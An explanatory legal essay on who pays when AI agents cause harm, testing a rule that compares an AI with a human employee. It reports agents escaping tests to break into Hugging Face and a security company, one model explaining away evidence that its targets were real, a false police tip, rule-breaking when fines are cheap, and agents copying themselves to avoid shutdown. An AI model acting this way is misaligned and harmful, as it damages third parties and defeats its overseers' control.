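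In July, Anthropic described the models' belief that they were in a simulation as arguably reasonable. By September, it had changed how much weight it gave to Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

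Under the doctrine of willful blindness, criminal law can treat a person who avoids learning the truth as knowing it. *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) requires that the person believe a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. Mythos 5 looked at the evidence and explained it away, which is close to willful blindness but doesn't clearly meet that test.

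A false briefing also exposes a weakness in the test. If the briefing fully excused the imagined employee, the company that gave it would owe nothing. A developer could then reduce its liability by telling every model that nothing it did was real. The victims therefore need a separate claim against the company for misinforming its own system.

### Whether the companies committed a crime

Lawyers disagree about whether the companies themselves could have violated the federal act. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think there is a plausible case against a company that disables a powerful model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the outside world. They rely on the act's section on recklessly causing damage. They also point out that a June 2026 executive order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases of hacking with AI.

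Their argument has a gap, because that section applies only to a person who first accesses a computer intentionally and without authorization, even if recklessness is enough for the damage. The two cases they cite do not fill this gap, because both involved intentional access, and OpenAI did not mean its models to enter Hugging Face. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed computers he had meant it only to enter. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker deliberately sent a customer's car a software update that allegedly damaged it.

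Alston & Bird think intent is much harder to prove when an agent does something neither its developer nor its user anticipated, though earlier warnings or disabled safeguards could change that. The closest case they found is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which a judge provisionally ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. An appeals court has suspended the order. Perplexity had allegedly continued after Amazon told it to stop, so there was much better evidence of what the company knew.

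English law leaves a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense only if they intend to gain access that they know is unauthorized. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) questions whether section 1 covers a company that was merely negligent or reckless in designing or containing its system. Section 3 covers recklessness about damaging a computer, but only if the person knows that their act is unauthorized.

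The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a criminal version of the human-equivalent test. If a court found that the AI had acted with intent, it would treat OpenAI as if the company itself had hacked Hugging Face. One reader replied that when a dog bites someone, its owner should pay for the stitches, but the law should not treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another pointed out that prosecutors would probably not charge OpenAI even if a human employee had done the hacking. Federal law lets them charge a company for a crime that an employee commits at work partly to benefit the company, but they seldom do so over one employee's misconduct. Treating the AI like an employee would therefore affect compensation more than punishment.

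### The suit against OpenAI

No criminal charge or settlement appears to have followed. In a public request rather than a lawsuit, Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to publish a full record of the models' actions and to provide "$100 million worth of computing power" for cyber defense, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed the first suit on September 29. It argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and wants a court to forbid further break-ins (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

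The nonprofit relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a system without permission or causes someone else's system to be accessed. It also cites the state's AB 316 to stop OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense, but it still has to prove knowledge. It argues that the agents themselves acted knowingly, which is essentially the human-equivalent test. It also argues that OpenAI's employees or officers knew what was happening or were willfully blind to it.

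The nonprofit must also show that it lost money or property because of the break-in, even though its own systems were not hacked. It says it had to divert staff and resources to respond. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from an association of doctors. Even if the nonprofit wins, Hugging Face will receive no damages, because the unfair competition law behind the suit does not provide for them.

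### A claim for careless testing

In a negligence claim, a court would examine how the companies ran their tests and could ignore what the models believed. The evidence against OpenAI is strong. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed a shared system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, but the managers handling the response did not know about the earlier discovery. Their ignorance is a weak excuse, since the law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs.

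Effective precautions were also available. OpenAI's technical report found that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* adds that a May paper on ExploitGym, whose sixteen authors included OpenAI staff, had documented related behavior. OpenAI had already seen its agents reach the internet, so it could foresee the general danger even if nobody knew about the flaw through which the models escaped.

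Anthropic's models had an open connection that nobody had checked, so they did not need to exploit an unknown flaw. Anthropic listed several precautions that it and Irregular could have taken, such as testing the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. TechSpot reports that Anthropic also admitted a "failure of operational security". A court would still have to decide how much blame belongs to Irregular.

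Rhode Island's H 8052 would work badly in this case because it releases a developer from strict liability if the user was negligent. Anthropic was both the developer and the user, so it might avoid strict liability by proving that it was negligent.

A negligence claim could fail even with excellent evidence of carelessness, because most of the known losses are financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover the income they lost when a gas leak drove residents away. Hugging Face's investigation costs may be unrecoverable for the same reason. The federal hacking law would cover those costs, but it expressly forbids suits over negligent software design. Hugging Face would therefore benefit from a rule that attributed the agents' deliberate break-in to OpenAI.

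### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about one of the killings. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) describes police anger at not finding out for months.

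If a temp had sent the tip while trying out websites for an employer, he would have been at least careless. If he knew that he had no information, he might also have committed a crime, because Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanor to pretend to give the police information about an offense. He was doing his assigned work, so his employer would be liable for any damage.

But there was almost no damage. Even if a detective had spent 40 hours on the tip at $60 an hour, the city would have lost only $2,400, and American courts often refuse to let a city recover the ordinary cost of police work. The more serious harm would be a delay in following a real lead, or a family's false hope that someone had come forward. Neither is easy to value, and a family would rarely have a negligence claim for distress alone.

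Small harms can add up when the same model runs many times. If agents sent 50,000 false tips a year and each took two minutes to check, police would lose nearly 1,700 hours. No single tip would be worth suing over, so a fine would probably do more than compensation to make developers careful.

### What the comparison would change

The human-equivalent test would help some of these victims much more than others.

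| Victim | Claim for careless testing | Human-equivalent test |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Strong evidence of carelessness, but mostly financial loss | Good claim, because the agents noted that they might lack permission |
| Company that Opus 4.7 attacked | Good claim if deleted records count as property damage | Good claim for the deleted records, even if the model made an honest mistake |
| Security company that Mythos 5 attacked | Doubtful, because the known loss is financial | Depends on whether the model knew that the internet was real |
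| Philadelphia police | Almost nothing to compensate | Almost nothing to compensate |

The test makes the false briefing easier to assess because a court can ask when a sensible employee would have stopped believing it. Mythos 5 went past that point, so an employee in its place would have been careless. But carelessness may not be enough for the security company to recover its loss, which appears to be purely financial. The company could recover its investigation costs under the federal hacking law if a court decided that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking a real system, but would probably recover nothing if the court decided that the model had only been careless.

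## Ways in which an AI is unlike any employee

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could change its models and its tests, but it could not dock the agents' pay, and no prosecutor could charge them. Employees who did the same would have had much more to fear. Comparing an AI to an employee leaves out this difference and several others that affect how well the human-equivalent test works.

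### Deterrence without a liable employee

When an employer is liable for an employee's conduct, the employee is still personally liable, and he may also lose his job or license or go to prison. These threats are useful because an employee often knows things that his employer cannot easily find out. A delivery driver knows whether he slept last night, but his employer would have to test or watch him.

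*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Wal-Mart usually cannot identify such a person in advance, but the employee can prevent the killings by not committing them. A legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would leave out the person best placed to stop the crime.

An AI has no savings or career to lose, so the law can deter only the companies and people around it. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the law professor Noam Kolt finds problems with each of the usual ways to discipline an agent. A company can stop using an AI system, but this may be expensive if the business depends on it, and a capable system might resist. Fines, prison and shame have no obvious effect on a system that does not value money, freedom or reputation. Developers could try to make a system value these things, but Kolt thinks this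 could backfire. A shopping agent that valued its own money would have a reason to take commissions at its user's expense, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. He adds that many AI mistakes come from a lack of ability, which threatening the system cannot fix.

Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic that penalties can deter AI agents. They point out that agents already change their plans to avoid delays, for example by moving a task to the cloud when old hardware would slow it down. They expect agents to avoid illegal conduct in the same way if a penalty would interfere with their goals, whether or not the agents feel anything like fear.

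Experiments support this only in part. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models each chose a supplier of printer toner for a simulated company. A state regulation required the supplier to be certified. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions only stated the requirement, ten models always obeyed it. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven of the twelve obeyed less often. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent, while five models still obeyed every time.

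The company would have paid the fine, so the agents that changed their behavior seem to have responded to the company's costs, as a loyal but unscrupulous buyer might. Liability can therefore influence an agent through the company that uses it. But a human buyer would also think about his own job. Some models also made poor trade-offs. In another version, the instructions said that a $7,200 fine was likely but that the company could use any supplier. Gemini chose a certified supplier only 18 percent of the time, although the fine was three times the saving.

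There is less reason to think that punishing an agent itself would work. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town of AI agents that could report and punish crimes. In one of their studies, a single agent received 54 of the 57 punishments, and the median time between a punishment and that agent's next crime was one hour of simulated time. The experiment used only one family of models, and the offender's instructions had encouraged it to misbehave. All three researchers had helped design the alternative they favored, which blocks crimes before they happen. *Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated crime fell as the threatened punishment grew. But its models were playing human citizens, so the result may only show that they can imitate how people respond to punishment.

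When an AI causes harm, there is no employee to sue, but this matters little to a victim who sues, since an employer usually pays anyway. It matters more when victims seldom sue. Suppose a shop's chatbot injures four customers a month, each of whom loses $10,000, but only one realizes what went wrong and sues. Checking the chatbot's answers would cost $15,000 a month and prevent $40,000 of harm, but it would save the shop only $10,000 in claims, so the shop has no financial reason to do it. A human assistant who feared for her job might have checked her answers anyway. A court could correct this by making the shop pay four times the loss of the customer who sued, but it would have to know how many victims had not sued. American courts also seldom award extra damages for mere carelessness. A regulator that inspected the chat logs and imposed fines would probably do better.

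Defenders of the comparison can reply that nobody can imprison a corporation either, a point Kolt notes the legal scholar Lawrence Solum made in 1992. Mukherjee and Chang observe that lawyers still debate whether financial penalties deter corporations adequately. But a corporation has shareholders who care about its profits and managers whom prosecutors can charge, while an AI has no such people inside it. The reply is therefore a better argument for making the company pay, as the human-equivalent test does, than for fining the AI.

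### One model, many copies

An employee can have only so many conversations in a day, while a developer can run as many copies of a model as its computers can support. Suppose a developer uses one model to run a health line that handles 10 million conversations a day, and in 1 in every 100,000 conversations the model gives careless advice that injures the caller. The model would then injure 100 people a day.

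The human-equivalent test is no harsher on a developer merely because its AI serves more people. An AI that handles 10 million conversations a day might injure 100 people a day. Human staff who made mistakes equally often would injure just as many. If each worker handled 40 conversations a day, the service would need 250,000 workers, perhaps spread over 2,500 clinics with 100 workers each. If each injury cost $50,000, the developer would owe $5 million a day, and each clinic would face one claim about every 25 days. Both work out to 50 cents per conversation.

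Human workers, however, make mistakes for different reasons, such as fatigue, mishearing a caller or forgetting part of their training, while copies of a model tend to make the same mistake for the same reason. This can be an advantage, since one correction protects every later caller, while the clinics would have to retrain their workers separately. But a bad update could also make every copy much worse overnight, which doesn't happen to a human workforce. If an update raised the error rate to 1 in 1,000, the model would injure 10,000 people on the first day and the developer would owe $500 million. If the developer went bankrupt, most of the victims might receive only a fraction of what it owed them, so lawmakers might require it to carry insurance or to introduce updates gradually.

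Dividing the work among many companies would not necessarily reduce this risk. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that agents that look independent could behave in highly correlated ways, because most are likely to run on a few leading models. He is discussing agents that write and interpret laws, but 2,500 clinics that all rented one model would have the same problem, and could all face claims on the same day.

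A court applying the test would also have to decide whether to imagine one employee answering the health line or millions. The choice would not matter in most negligence cases, because one careless answer is enough.

Whether the model is compared to one employee or several matters more when a claim depends on earlier warnings. Suppose callers complain about some advice on Monday and the model repeats it on Tuesday. An employee who had heard the complaints and repeated the advice would look reckless, which could support punitive damages, while a different employee who had heard nothing would only be careless. It makes more sense to examine what the developer did, since it received the complaints and could have corrected every copy.

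The number of acts can also affect how much insurance pays. Liability policies often have a limit for each "occurrence", and many American courts count occurrences by cause rather than by injury. If the bad update was a single occurrence under a policy with a $10 million limit, the insurer would pay at most $10 million towards the $500 million. Ten thousand unrelated mistakes by employees would probably count as separate occurrences, each with its own limit.

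### Counting AI agents

It may be unclear whose agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a homeowner who lets an AI assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which agent chose that connection.

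Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity separates AI agents by their goals, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved.

The human-equivalent test requires only thin identity. If all 17 copies worked for one company, the victim would not need to know which copy was at fault, just as someone whose piano falls down the stairs need not know which of the company's movers let go. But an employer's payroll shows who works for it, and AI agents often leave no comparable record. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can create short-lived helpers or lasting copies with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each one acts. If the victim does not know whom to sue as a result, the test cannot help.

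Deterring the agents themselves would require thick identity, which is much harder to establish. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty misbehaves, people blame Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behavior. If the twins care only that at least one of them gets what she wants, punishing either one alone achieves nothing. Copies of a model could resemble the twins in either case, and nobody can reliably tell which by examining the copies' internals. An agent may also combine models from several companies, or change piece by piece until nothing of the original remains.

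Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts and defend lawsuits. Each of its actions would carry a digital signature, which a victim could trace to the A-corp and its registered owners. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Damages would come out of the money the A-corp needs for computing power. The AIs running it would therefore have a reason to avoid torts and choose their helpers carefully, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money.

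The proposal would create a defendant that has something to lose, without requiring anyone to count the AIs inside it. But the A-corp will be careful only if its AIs respond to penalties, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they do. The proposal could also leave victims worse off. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, under which the owners ordinarily lose no more than they invested. If an owner put $20,000 into an A-corp and it caused a $50,000 injury, the victim could be $30,000 short. Under the human-equivalent test, a company that ran the same agent directly would owe the full $50,000.

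Courts can make owners who abuse the corporate form pay personally, but victims cannot count on this. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man allegedly ran a New York taxi fleet through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable to a pedestrian hit by one of the cabs. Arbel and colleagues would accept stricter rules if limited liability worked badly. Compulsory insurance would be the simplest way to give victims of an A-corp as much protection as the test would.

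### Acts no human could perform

O'Keefe expects the comparison with humans to become strained and lists things that AI agents may soon be able to do but people cannot: read dozens of books a day with perfect recall, copy themselves, erase their own memories, talk to hundreds of people at once and communicate in artificial languages.

Often, though, a court could imagine a person doing the same thing with a suitable tool. Suppose an agent planning a school trip requests 10,000 pages a second from a small museum's website and crashes it. Nobody can click that fast, but a person can write a program that sends requests at that rate. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court ordered a company to stop using software that searched eBay's site about 100,000 times a day. A court judging the agent would still have to decide whether to describe its act as reading public web pages, which is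 lawful, or as knowingly sending enough requests to crash a site, which may not be.

Courts can also apply the test to an AI with perfect recall. Suppose a travel agency's AI books a cooking class that uses peanuts for a customer who mentioned a severe allergy three years earlier. A human travel agent might have forgotten the message without being careless. But if the AI had the message in front of it when it made the booking, the court should compare it with a travel agent who had the message open on her desk. If the message was in an archive, the court could consider whether a careful travel agent would have looked there.

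An AI can talk to hundreds of people at once, which changes the comparison with an employee. Suppose a landlord's AI takes calls from 300 tenants at the same time, and 12 of them mention a faint smell. None of these calls is alarming by itself, but together they suggest a gas leak. A receptionist who took one of them might reasonably do nothing, so the AI should be compared with a call center whose staff share notes. That replaces the imagined employee with an organization. The court would then be deciding how a careful landlord should handle information from tenants, as it would in an ordinary negligence claim against the landlord.

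The comparison helps less when an agent copies itself to avoid a shutdown. If it copies itself to a university's server without permission, the university may have the same claim it would have against a person who secretly ran a program there. If it copies itself to its owner's spare computer, there may be no injury and no tort, even though the owner can no longer rely on the off switch. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to write a rule for AI systems.

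Artificial languages would make evidence harder to find. If OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages that no person could understand, a court would have to infer the agents' purpose from their actions.

O'Keefe thinks the law may also need rules on when several copies of a model count as one actor. He worries that constantly comparing AI with humans will discourage lawmakers from developing such rules, though he accepts that this problem may be solvable. The landlord's case suggests that courts could make some progress by comparing a group of copies with a team.

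### What a company can inspect and change

A developer can test and change a model more thoroughly than an employer could a person, and can also learn more about how it works. Kolt points out that agents can keep detailed records automatically, and that developers know how a system is built, what data they trained it on and what intermediate reasoning it wrote down. Researchers have even built deceptive models to test whether safety measures would work on them.

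A developer can test an AI far more extensively than an employer can test an employee, and this can reveal faults that the human-equivalent test would excuse. Suppose a nurse on a telephone line is slightly less likely to send older women with chest pain to the hospital than men with the same symptoms. She takes three such calls a month, and a competent nurse might have made any one of her decisions, so neither she nor her employer can see the pattern. If a model has the same tendency, its developer can give it 100,000 invented cases that differ only in the patient's sex, find the pattern in an afternoon and retrain the model.

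A woman who had a heart attack after the model told her to stay at home would lose under the test, because a competent nurse might have given the same advice. She would have a better claim that a careful developer would have compared the model's advice to women and men. The model could also help her prove causation, because its decision can be repeated, unlike a nurse's. An expert could replay her conversation 1,000 times as it happened and 1,000 times with only the sex changed. If the model recommended the hospital 300 times for her and 700 times for a man, the bias probably affected her treatment.

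Inspection has limits. Kolt warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and that people outside the leading companies seldom have access to training data or safety tests. The woman would probably need a court order before her expert could replay anything.

The volume of records is another obstacle. If a person needed one minute to review each of the health line's 10 million daily conversations, the developer would need nearly 21,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Kolt observes that so much human supervision would defeat the purpose of using AI. Other AI systems could review the conversations, but they may have the same faults. For example, a monitor based on the same model might approve the bad advice.

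The power to change a model also affects who should pay for the harm it causes. Kolt would consider each company's ability to prevent harm and to pay for it, including whether the company had seen the safety tests and could alter the design. He prefers this to a rule based on how much control a company exercises, because such a rule might reward companies for leaving their agents unsupervised. The Restatement's test for employment already reduces that danger, because it counts a right to control even if the employer never uses it. But a clinic that rents a model may have no right to retrain it or see its test results, so Kolt's approach would hold the developer more responsible.

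Kolt fears that if courts held specialized agents to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might stop building specialized agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources and less reliable systems. A court could avoid much of this problem by applying the same standard to any system that does the same job, because a developer would then gain nothing by offering a general chatbot in place of a medical one.

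Defenders of the human-equivalent test can treat it as a minimum, as MacCarthy does for cars, and still accept that companies should do more than employers. Ayres and Balkin's principle that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a person with an AI requires only that minimum. The woman with the heart attack could then lose under the test but still sue over the missing comparison between men and women.
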